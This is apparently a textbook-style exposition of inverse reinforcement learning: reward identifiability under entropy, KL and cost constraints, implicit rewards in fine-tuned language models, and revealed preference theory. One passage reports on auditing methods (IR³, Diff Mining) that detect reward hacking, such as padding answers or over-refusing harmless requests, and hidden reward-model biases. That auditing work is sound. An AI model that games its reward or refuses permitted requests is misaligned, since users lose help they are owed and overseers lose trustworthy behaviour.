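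If the observer has recorded trajectories rather than the policy itself, the rewards of moves that the agent can never reach are also undetermined. For a strictly optimal agent, the invariances are far wider and include every change to the reward that keeps the same actions best in each state.

Skalse and colleagues add that none of this ambiguity matters to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same town. All of these results rely on entropy in particular. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that identifiability up to shaping generally fails for regularisers that allow zero probabilities.

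### A reference policy other than chance

An entropy regulariser draws the agent towards choosing all actions equally often. A *KL penalty* draws it towards some other *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which might be a habit or a factory setting. The agent pays $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

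in each state it visits. The derivation goes through as before, with $\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $\log p$, and gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

An entropy penalty is the special case of a KL penalty in which the reference policy is uniform. Under a KL penalty, the evidence of reward is how far the agent has moved from the reference, so an observer who looks only at how often the agent takes each action can badly misjudge the reward.

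Take a single choice between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and let $\beta=1$. The reference policy is $(0.9,0.1)$, so the agent starts with a strong habit of taking the first action. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward gives weights of $0.9$ and $0.1\,e^2\approx0.74$, which scale to the policy $(0.55,0.45)$. The reward has more than quadrupled the share of the second action, yet the agent still takes the first more often. An observer who assumes a uniform reference computes $\log(0.45/0.55)\approx-0.20$ and concludes that the agent slightly prefers the first action. Dividing by the reference probabilities first restores the true gap:

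$$\log\frac{0.451}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.549}{0.9}\approx1.51+0.49=2.00 .$$

In this example, the sign comes out wrong whenever the reward gap is below $\beta\log 9\approx2.2\beta$, because the gap is then too small to overcome the habit. A designer who chooses the reward can compensate for the habit through *reward shaping*, in a looser sense of the term. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) shows that when a KL-penalised language model's prior habits conflict with the user's true utility, an adjusted reward serves the user better than using that utility as the reward.

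Knowing the reference is not enough, because the policy depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$:

| Observer's assumption about the reference | Assumed $\beta$ | Inferred gap (second reward minus first) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | −0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 2.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | 4.00 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | any | 0 |

Doubling both the reward gap and the penalty weight $\beta$ leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot determine the scale of the reward without knowing $\beta$. In the last row, the observer assumes the behaviour is pure habit and infers no preference. If both the reference and $\beta$ are unknown, the choices are compatible with any reward gap.

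### Where the derivation needs a softmax agent

People are rarely exact softmax optimisers, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, but much of the derivation doesn't require them to be. Estimating $\pi$ from a long record requires only that the agent keeps to one policy, and the last rearrangement is algebra. The derivation does need exact optimisation for the condition that the agent can gain nothing by moving probability between actions. This condition makes differences in log-probability proportional to differences in long-run value.

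Suppose instead that an agent picks the better of two actions 90% of the time, however much better it is. The formula with a uniform reference returns a gap of $\beta\log9\approx2.2\beta$ whether the true gap is 0.1 or 100. The observer gets the order of the actions right, but the size of the gap is an artefact of the formula.

The formula for $Q$ adds a weaker requirement, that the agent values the future according to that formula, which accounts for the agent's own later randomness. Skalse and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses at random now but plans as if it would act optimally from the next step on. They prove that its policy determines the reward up to the same two kinds of change. But the rewards that fit a given policy generally differ between the two agents, so an observer who confuses the agents can infer a reward outside the correct set.

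The observer can't detect such mistakes from how well the formula fits the agent's behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is exactly optimal for some reward, so the formula will fit even an agent that has no reward.

### Language models as KL-penalised agents

With many language models, the observer knows there is a KL penalty because developers added it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons, then train the language model further to score highly on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this field as a form of IRL, since developers have to infer the reward from human data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising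 the learned reward alone may lead the model to exploit errors in it. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, with the model from before this further training as the reference.

Treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as a single action. There is no next state, so only one unknown number per prompt remains:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

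Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this equation to simplify training. In the usual model of human comparisons, the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. The developer can then fit the language model to the comparisons as a classification problem, without a separate reward model. The term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the model's *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form loses no generality, because any reward can be written this way after adding a suitable constant for each prompt, and such constants change neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy.

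We can also use the equation to recover a reward from a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has tripled the probability of one response and halved that of another response to the same prompt, the first response's reward is higher by $\beta\log6\approx1.8\beta$. Rewards for responses to different prompts cannot be compared this way, because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) breaks the implicit reward down into *tokens*, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, and the paper uses the individual terms in place of a reward model's single score. Here the state is the text so far and $V$ changes with every token, so each term is a shaped reward. A high term may mean that the token made a good ending more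 likely, not that the token itself has a high reward. Over a complete response the shaping terms cancel, as on the robot's trips, except for the constant for the prompt.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) extends the idea to models trained only to copy expert responses. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, this training is equivalent to a form of IRL. It then extracts a reward for each token from the trained model and uses it for further reinforcement learning. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), reports more broadly that any model trained to predict the next token contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. The existence of such a reward is unsurprising, since Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that any policy with positive probabilities has one. Experiments are needed to show whether the reward is useful, and its existence is not evidence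 that the model was optimising it.

Even for models trained on a reward, the equation holds only if training included the penalty and came close to its optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the KL term as optional in current practice. Without it, $\beta$ is zero and the formula cannot recover the reward. A different technique, *best-of-N*, draws $N$ responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward attainable for each amount of KL divergence, and in its experiments best-of-N comes close to that limit throughout. Even so, if a model imitated best-of-N perfectly, the formula would recover the order of the rewards but not the true gaps between them, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses.

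As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out, KL-penalised training reweights responses that the reference model could already produce and gives no probability to responses it could not. An observer can therefore learn nothing about the reward of those excluded responses from the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

### Recovering rewards from trained models

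The most direct test of reward recovery is to train a model on a known reward, hide that reward, and try to reconstruct it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR³* with five published reward models, starting from a version of the language model Llama-2-7B. Their method needs only samples from the original and fine-tuned models, not their probabilities. They train a separate network to identify which of five responses to a prompt came from the fine-tuned model, when the other four came from the original. Up to a constant for each prompt, the optimal score for a response is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals the reward divided by $\beta$.

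The rank correlation between the recovered and the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on 84–88% of pairwise comparisons. In a separate test, increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs of responses raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but adding more data improved it little. None of these measures depends on the scale of the reward, so they don't show whether the method could recover $\beta$.

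Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model afresh on the recovered reward, with the same settings as before. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's responses to those of the first fine-tuned model in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. One set of results compares several ways of reproducing the fine-tuned model:

| Model | True reward | KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | Win rate against it |
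|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 0.046 | 18.2% |
| Copying the fine-tuned model's responses | 3.78 | 0.044 | 38.5% |
| Retraining on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.55 | 0 | 50.0% |

Retraining regained 94% of the increase in true reward. The original model's KL divergence was only 0.046, and retraining cut it by about half, so the low final divergence is weaker evidence of success than the paper claims. Even a perfect match could not have shown that the recovered reward was the original one, because rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt lead to the same model. Beigi and colleagues accept this and seek only a reward that explains how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour.

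They aim to find *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in its reward model, such as by padding its answers because longer ones score better. They split the recovered reward into interpretable features and flag those that contribute unusually much on known examples of hacking. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hacking it targets, so it is of limited use against kinds nobody has anticipated.

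*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian IRL to a language model and reports the ambiguity in the reward by tracking how far successive rounds of data narrow the range of plausible rewards. This requires a simpler reward, a weighted sum of fixed features, and weak features can hide the structure of the task. The paper tested this method on small and medium-sized models, with a classifier in place of the true reward, so it is uncertain how well the method works on larger models.

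Auditors can also use the probability ratios directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the objectives of fine-tuning in the differences between two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For a given preceding text, these differences equal $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant, so they give the token-level implicit reward up to an unknown scale. The paper describes how hard auditing is without such tools. In one set of exercises, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of researchers' work.

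*Diff Mining* describes an earlier technique, logit diff amplification, which enlarges the differences and has the model generate text with them, so that rare behaviour appears more often. For a single choice, doubling the differences has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The agent with the policy $(0.55,0.45)$ would then take the second action 86% of the time, and an observer could see its preference without knowing the reference policy.

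## Which rewards fit an agent held by a constraint

The formulas in the last section assume that only an entropy or KL penalty limits the agent's pursuit of reward. If the agent has also reached a cost limit, the same formulas can return a wrong reward, however much of its behaviour is recorded. For an observer who knows the cost function, the threshold and the transition law, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out the complete set of rewards that fit such an agent, and their result has a simple geometric meaning.

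### The normal cone

Every occupancy measure is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The points that satisfy the flow equations and the cost limit form a solid with flat faces, or a polygon in two dimensions. A reward is a direction in the same space. Because $J$ is a weighted sum, an agent without a regulariser chooses the point in this shape furthest in the direction of its reward.

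Now suppose an observer sees only where the agent stopped. If it stopped in the middle of an edge, its reward must point straight out from that edge, because any tilt would have made one of the two corners better. (The zero reward also fits, as always.) If it stopped at a corner, its reward could point anywhere in the fan between the perpendiculars to the two edges that meet there. This fan is the *normal cone*. For a convex set and a point $\mu$ in it, the normal cone contains every direction $h$ for which

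$$\sum_{s,a} h(s,a)\,\bigl(\mu'(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr)\le 0\qquad\text{for all permitted }\mu',$$

meaning that no permitted point lies further along $h$ than $\mu$ does.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the rewards that fit an unregularised, unconstrained agent in this way, and fix the scale by considering only non-negative rewards that sum to one. The same cone appears in linear optimisation generally. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that the cone depends only on the observed solution, so observing the same solution again does not narrow it.

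In the delivery robot's town, the polygon shrinks to a line segment, with "always River Road" at one end and "always Market Street" at the other. The limit $b=0.03$ cuts the segment a third of the way along, and the robot stops at the cut. The normal cone there contains every reward that doesn't fall in the direction of Market Street. If the delivery is worth 10 and River Road is neutral, this means $r_M\ge-0.9$. An observer would learn the same from a robot without a limit that always took Market Street, because each robot has gone as far towards Market Street as it can. But an observer who doesn't know about the limit sees a robot using both routes, infers that they are equally good, and concludes that $r_M=-0.9$, when the true value is 0.

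### The complete set of rewards

A regulariser changes this picture in one respect. The agent now maximises $J-f$, and a small change in the occupancy measure alters $f$ in proportion to its gradient. So it is $r-\nabla f(\mu)$, rather than $r$ itself, that must lie in the normal cone. Theorem 4.5 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour states this condition and works out the cone. With a single cost, $\mu$ is optimal for $r$ if and only if

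$$r(s,a)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mu(s,a)}+\Bigl[v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr]+\xi\,c(s,a)-e(s,a)$$

for some choice of the three unknowns $v$, $\xi$ and $e$. The function $v$ can take any value in each state. The multiplier $\xi$ is non-negative, and is zero unless the constraint is active. The amounts $e(s,a)$ are also non-negative, and are zero for every action the agent takes. Corollary 4.7 applies this to the inverse problem: if the agent is optimal for some reward, the rewards of this form are exactly the ones that constrained IRL can return.

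The regulariser's gradient is the term the observer can compute from the policy. It is $\beta\log\pi$ for an entropy penalty, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a KL penalty, and zero for an agent without a regulariser. The bracketed term is potential shaping. These two terms make up the result of the last section.

The new cost term arises because an agent at its limit already takes the costly actions as often as it may, so a reward that makes them more attractive doesn't change its behaviour. The observer can therefore add any non-negative multiple of the cost to a reward that fits, and it will still fit. If there are several constraints, the observer can add a separate multiple of the cost for each active one, but not for those with slack.

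The last term covers actions that the agent never takes. Lowering the reward of such an action only gives the agent more reason to avoid it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the special case with no regulariser, no cost and a fixed number of steps, in which a reward fits if it is a shaping term minus a non-negative amount on unused actions. That amount is what the agent would lose by taking the action once. For a free robot that always takes River Road, $r_M=-0.9$ makes the routes equal, and subtracting $e$ gives every lower value. This agrees with the inequality $r_M\le-0.9$ from Ng and Russell's method in the first section.

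The formula follows from the optimality conditions for the linear programme, with $f$ subtracted from its objective. The Lagrangian has a multiplier $v(s')$ for each flow equation, $\xi$ for the cost limit and $e(s,a)$ for the constraint $\mu(s,a) \ge 0$. Each $\mu(s,a)$ contributes $\mu(s,a)$ to the flow equation for $s$ and $-\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\mu(s,a)$ to the equation for each next state $s'$. Collecting the multipliers of $\mu(s,a)$ gives the bracket, and setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the formula. As before, $\xi$ and $e$ are zero where their inequalities have slack.

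To check the other direction, take a reward of this form and let the agent switch from $\mu$ to any other permitted $\mu'$. Since $f$ is convex, the change in $J-f$ is at most

$$\sum_{s,a}\Bigl(r-\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mu}\Bigr)(\mu'-\mu)=\xi\,\bigl(B(\mu')-b\bigr)-\sum_{s,a}e(s,a)\,\mu'(s,a)\;\le\;0 .$$

The shaping term drops out because $\mu$ and $\mu'$ satisfy the same flow equations. Neither remaining term can be positive, so the switch gains nothing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a more general argument, based on convex conjugates, which also covers regularisers with kinks, where a set of possible slopes replaces the single gradient.

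The second direction always holds, but the first direction relies on Slater's condition, which an outright ban does not meet. Suppose an agent with an entropy regulariser has two actions and may never take the second. It takes the first action whatever the rewards are, so every reward fits. But the slope of the entropy is infinite where an action has probability zero, so the gradient does not exist and the formula returns no rewards.

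### The capped action, worked backwards

The one-state example from the section on constraints shows how much the cost term matters. The agent has an entropy regulariser with $\beta=1$ and may take the second of its two actions with probability at most $3/4$. The observer sees the policy $(1/4,3/4)$, knows $\beta$, and wants to recover the true rewards, which are 0 and 2.

The gradient of the regulariser is $\log\pi+1$, or about $-0.39$ for the first action and $0.71$ for the second. With only one state, shaping adds the same constant to both rewards, so only the gap between them matters. The agent takes both actions, so $e=0$. The cap is on the second action, so the cost term raises that reward alone:

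$$r_2-r_1=\ln 3+\xi\approx1.10+\xi,\qquad \xi\ge0 .$$

An observer who ignores the cap sets $\xi=0$ and wrongly concludes that the gap is exactly 1.10. An observer who takes the cap into account correctly concludes only that the gap is at least 1.10. On a plot with one reward on each axis, the rewards with a gap of exactly 1.10 form a line, and those with a gap of at least 1.10 form the half-plane on one side of it. The true reward lies inside the half-plane, away from the line.

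More data would not change either answer, but loosening the cap to 0.85 would help by raising the lower bound on the gap to 1.73.

An algorithm that returns a single reward can undo the benefit of modelling the constraint. Suppose it picks the smallest reward that fits, measured by the sum of squares. The smallest reward in the half-plane is $(-0.55,0.55)$, whose gap is 1.10. An observer who ignored the cap would get the same answer. To benefit from the constrained analysis, the observer must either report the whole range or have further information that narrows it.

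### Penalties that keep every action in use

Like a limit on cost, the boundary at which an agent stops taking some action altogether hides information. Whether the agent reaches this boundary depends on the regulariser. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two regularisers in the same example with the cap removed.

With entropy, the observer recovers the true gap of 2, as before. With the squared norm $f=\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, an agent that takes the second action with probability $p$ maximises

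$$2p-\tfrac12\bigl(p^2+(1-p)^2\bigr).$$

The slope is $3-2p$, which is still 1 at $p=1$, so the agent drops the first action entirely. The gradient at $p=1$ is $(0,1)$, and the unused action contributes a non-negative term $e$, so the observer can conclude only that the reward gap is at least 1.

The squared norm does reveal small differences. For a gap $g$ between 0 and 1, the best probability of taking the second action is $p=(1+g)/2$. An observer who sees the agent take that action 70% of the time can therefore infer a gap of 0.4. Once the gap reaches 1, the agent always takes the second action, so the observer can infer only that the gap is at least 1.

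With both regularisers, as well as none, the example gives six cases. The true gap is 2 in all of them:

| Regulariser | Cap on the second action | Observed policy | Gaps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | none | (0.12, 0.88) | exactly 2 |
| Entropy | 3/4 | (0.25, 0.75) | 1.10 or more |
| Squared norm | none | (0, 1) | 1 or more |
| Squared norm | 3/4 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 or more |
| None | none | (0, 1) | 0 or more |
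| None | 3/4 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 or more |

Without a regulariser, an observer who knows about the cap loses no information because of it, since the behaviour shows only which action is better, with or without the cap. The loss is greatest with an entropy regulariser, where the cap turns an exact answer into a lower bound.

The two regularisers differ in their slopes near zero. The slope of the entropy grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, so giving the action a small enough probability gains the agent more than it loses in reward. The squared norm has a finite slope there, which a large enough difference in reward can outweigh. Assumption 4.9 generalises the entropy's property by requiring that $f$ be differentiable and that the length of its gradient tend to infinity as the occupancy measure approaches the edge of the unconstrained set, where some action's share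 is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call regularisers of this kind "steep". Entropy meets the condition, as does a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every action a positive probability. The squared norm does not, and neither does sparse Tsallis entropy, an alternative to ordinary entropy that lets the policy give poor actions zero probability.

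If the regulariser is steep, the term $e$ disappears from the formula, but the cost term stays. Steepness keeps the agent's probabilities above zero but doesn't stop it from reaching its cost limit. The entropy has a finite slope at the cap of $3/4$, so once the agent reaches the cap, its policy stays the same however strongly its reward favours exceeding it.

Even without a cost limit, steepness guarantees less in practice than in theory. With $\beta=1$ and a gap of 14, an agent takes the worse action about once in 1.2 million choices. An observer with a record of a few thousand choices would probably never see that action, and so could not distinguish this agent from one that never takes it.

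### Finding a reward that fits

The formula describes the compatible rewards but isn't yet a method for computing one, since a reward built from a few features may not match it exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead state constrained IRL as an optimisation problem. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of occupancy measures that respect the limit, $\mathcal R$ the set of candidate rewards, and $\mu^E$ the observed occupancy measure. The observer solves

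$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\bigl(\mu(s,a)-\mu^E(s,a)\bigr)-f(\mu).$$

For each candidate reward, the inner maximisation finds the best the agent could have done within its limit. Adding the constant $f(\mu^E)$ gives the agent's *shortfall*, which is how far its actual behaviour falls below that best. The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the behaviour is optimal for the candidate. So if $\mathcal R$ contains any compatible rewards, the solutions are exactly those rewards. Otherwise, the solution is the reward with the smallest shortfall.

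The same formulation without constraints underlies maximum-entropy IRL. The only difference here is that the inner maximisation keeps to the cost limit, but that difference decides whether the true reward is among the solutions. For the agent with policy $(1/4,3/4)$, the shortfalls are as follows:

| Candidate gap | Shortfall if the observer includes the cap | Shortfall if the observer ignores it |
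|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (true) | 0 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.694 |

An observer who ignores the cap rejects the true reward, because an agent with a gap of 2 could have gained 0.065 by taking the second action more often, though this would have exceeded the cap. If the observer includes the cap, the shortfall is zero for every gap from 1.10 upwards, so it gives a solver no basis for choosing among these gaps.

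To solve the problem with an entropy penalty, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour repeat three updates. They first take a small policy step that improves the policy's score under the reward $r-\xi c$. They then increase the reward's weight on features that the observed agent collects more often than the current policy does. Finally, they adjust the shadow price $\xi$ based on the policy's cost, as in the Lagrangian method for constrained training. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also treats an unknown reward with known costs, and likewise combines maximum-entropy IRL with a Lagrangian for the limit. It adds a regulariser on the reward function to stop a very flexible reward from overfitting the record.

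### How many trajectories are enough

The observer estimates $\mu^E$ by counting how often each state-action pair occurs in the recorded trajectories, discounting later steps. Flexible rewards are a problem because they can make the learner fit the sampling error in this estimate. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum turns the task into finding a permitted occupancy measure close to the estimate, where the candidate rewards determine how to measure closeness. If every reward is a candidate, the learner must match the estimate exactly.

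The sample bound, Theorem 5.1, therefore assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value of any feature. For an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to record

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil\quad\text{trajectories up to step}\quad T=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/8R)}{\ln\gamma}\right\rceil .$$

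The theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the behaviour that is optimal for the recovered reward scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the agent's own behaviour on $J-f$ under the agent's true reward.

For example, with 20 features valued between $-1$ and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, $3200\times\ln 800$, or 21,391, trajectories are enough, each running to step 42. Halving the error quadruples this to about 86,000, while doubling the number of features adds only about 2,200. These numbers come from a worst-case argument, so a particular problem may need far fewer trajectories.

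The proof bounds the error in the observer's estimates of the agent's expected feature totals. Cutting off the trajectories at step $T$ changes each total by at most $\varepsilon/8$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, sampling error changes each by at most $\varepsilon/4$ with the required probability. Since the reward weights add up to at most 1, the min-max objective shifts by less than $\varepsilon/2$ for every candidate reward at once. This shift can occur both when the observer chooses a reward and when the resulting behaviour is scored under the true one, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon$.

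Theorem 5.1 guarantees near-optimal behaviour under the true reward, but it does not guarantee recovery of that reward. In the capped example, candidate gaps of 1.10, 2 and 5 all lead to the policy $(1/4,3/4)$, which is optimal under the true reward, although two of the three candidate rewards are wrong. When $f$ is an entropy penalty, the theorem also bounds how far the recovered policy is from the agent's own. The sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits, is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. This bound applies to the threshold and transition law under which the observer recorded the agent.

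Without constraints, the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is now better. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study agents with an entropy regulariser and rewards that are linear in known features. They prove that the error shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, so halving the error takes about twice as many trajectories. They class their own earlier bound as slow because its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many.

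The newer theorem also bounds the error in the reward weights, which the 2023 theorem does not. This bound requires the shortfall to curve upwards in every direction around the best weights. An active cost limit can remove that curvature. With the cap in the example, the shortfall is flat for all gaps above 1.10, so no amount of data would bring the estimated gap closer to 2.

### What the theorem assumes

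The 2023 results apply to problems with finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended the identifiability results for entropy-regularised agents to continuous spaces, but the extension does not include cost limits.

The characterisation of compatible rewards also assumes that the agent is exactly optimal and that the observer knows its policy exactly. Relaxing these assumptions can widen the set considerably. Kim and colleagues study several imperfect agents without regularisers or cost limits, each with a stated bound on how far it falls short of optimal. The observer keeps only the rewards consistent with every agent's bound. The same idea applies to the capped agent. If the observer knows only that the agent's shortfall is at most 0.05, the lower bound on the gap drops from 1.10 to about 0.40.

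In some environments, an observer can learn almost nothing about an agent's reward from knowing that its behaviour is nearly optimal. The 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives an example with two states, in which the agent prefers one state but its actions barely affect where it goes next. Its behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which favours the other state. If the observer gives this reversed reward to an agent that can control its movements, that agent will tend to leave the state the original agent preferred.

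Finally, the observer must know which costs limit the agent. If the observer leaves out an active cost, the formula lacks that cost's term and the resulting set may exclude the true reward, as happened with the answer of exactly 1.10. Including a limit that the agent doesn't face is a safer mistake, provided the observed behaviour respects it, because the set of compatible rewards may be larger than necessary but still contains the true one.

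## What behaviour at a constraint boundary reveals

When an agent has reached a cost limit, its behaviour gives only a lower bound on how much it values the costly action. Krishnamurthy and Yin nevertheless advise observers to look for the reward near the limit, because the agent's best policy lies there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an active limit generally prevents an observer from recovering the reward up to potential shaping. These claims rest on different premises, though they seem to conflict.

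Krishnamurthy and Yin argue as follows:

1. At the agent's best policy the constraint is active, so $B=b$.
2. The agent maximises $J-\lambda(B-b)^2$ with a very large $\lambda$, so any policy whose cost is far from $b$ scores badly.
3. The observer sees noisy gradients of this objective at many different policies.
4. The observer should therefore estimate the objective at policies with $B\approx b$.

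Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead assume an observer who sees a single policy, which is optimal under an active limit, and who knows the cost function but not the shadow price $\xi$. The cost term in their formula for the compatible rewards can then have any non-negative weight.

The first conclusion is about how the objective varies among policies near the limit, and the second is about how much reward the agent would gain by going past it. Suppose a fence crosses a hillside and a hiker wants to get as high as possible without climbing over. A surveyor can measure how the ground rises and falls along the fence. But someone who sees only where the hiker stopped learns that the ground beyond the fence doesn't fall away, not how steeply it rises.

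### Direction without size

At a smooth optimum on the boundary, the optimality conditions give $\nabla_\theta J=\xi\,\nabla_\theta B$. An observer who knows the cost function can compute $\nabla_\theta B$, which gives the direction of the reward gradient. The gradient's size depends on $\xi$, which the agent's behaviour does not determine.

The observer learns more from the direction when the policy has more free parameters. In the capped-action example, the policy has only one, the probability of the second action, so the direction is only a sign. With three actions, the policy has two. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the entropy weight $\beta$ is 1, and the probability of the third action is capped at $3/4$. The agent takes the third action with probability $3/4$ and divides the remaining quarter between the first two in the ratio $1:e$, which gives the policy $(0.07,0.18,0.75)$. From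 that ratio, the observer recovers the gap between the first two rewards, which is exactly 1. For the third reward, the observer can infer only that it exceeds the first by at least 2.41, while the true difference is 4.

A consumer with a fixed budget is the textbook case in economics. Suppose someone spends $b=100$ on food and books, which both cost 1 per unit, and that the quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ bring a utility of $a_1\log x_1+a_2\log x_2$. With prices $c_1$ and $c_2$, the optimality condition for each good is

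$$\frac{a_i}{x_i}=\xi\,c_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i x_i=\frac{a_i}{\xi}.$$

Spending on each good is proportional to its weight. A consumer who spends 75 on food and 25 on books therefore has weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Weights of 3 and 1 with a shadow price of 0.04 lead to these purchases, and so do weights of 30 and 10 with a shadow price of 0.4.

The ratio also depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If the utility were $a_1\sqrt{x_1}+a_2\sqrt{x_2}$, the same purchases would imply weights of 1.73 to 1. A change in prices can distinguish the two forms. If the price of food doubles, a consumer with logarithmic utility still spends 75% of the budget on food, while one with square-root utility reduces that share to 60%.

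### Afriat's theorem

Economists can use several budgets at once without assuming any form for the utility. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964; journal publication 1967) asks when a finite list of purchases could come from a single consumer who maximises utility. For each purchase $t$, the observer knows the prices $c_t$ and the chosen bundle $x_t$. If another bundle would have cost no more at those prices, the consumer has shown a preference for $x_t$, and if it would have cost less, the preference is strict. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any chain of such preferences that returns to its starting point and includes a strict step. Hal Varian named the axiom in 1982, in the restatement of Afriat's theorem that economists now use.

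Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as the equivalence of four conditions:

- Some preference ordering explains all the purchases, and under it every bundle has a better one close by.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers $u_t$ and $\xi_t>0$ such that $u_s\le u_t+\xi_t\,c_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$ for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$.
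- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all the purchases.

The requirement in the first condition excludes a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles. Such indifference would explain any purchases, just as an all-zero reward explains any behaviour in IRL. The third condition contains the gradient argument. If the utility is smooth and concave, its gradient at $x_t$ is $\xi_t c_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the shadow price of that budget, and the utility never exceeds its tangent plane at $x_t$. The inequality is this bound applied to each of the other purchases.

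Conversely, an observer who has found such numbers can build a utility function from the planes:

$$U(x)=\min_t\bigl\{u_t+\xi_t\,c_t\cdot(x-x_t)\bigr\}.$$

The inequalities ensure that $U(x_t)=u_t$. For any bundle the consumer could have afforded instead of $x_t$, the last term for purchase $t$ is zero or negative, so the bundle's utility is at most $u_t$. The hard part of the theorem is proving that GARP guarantees that the numbers exist.

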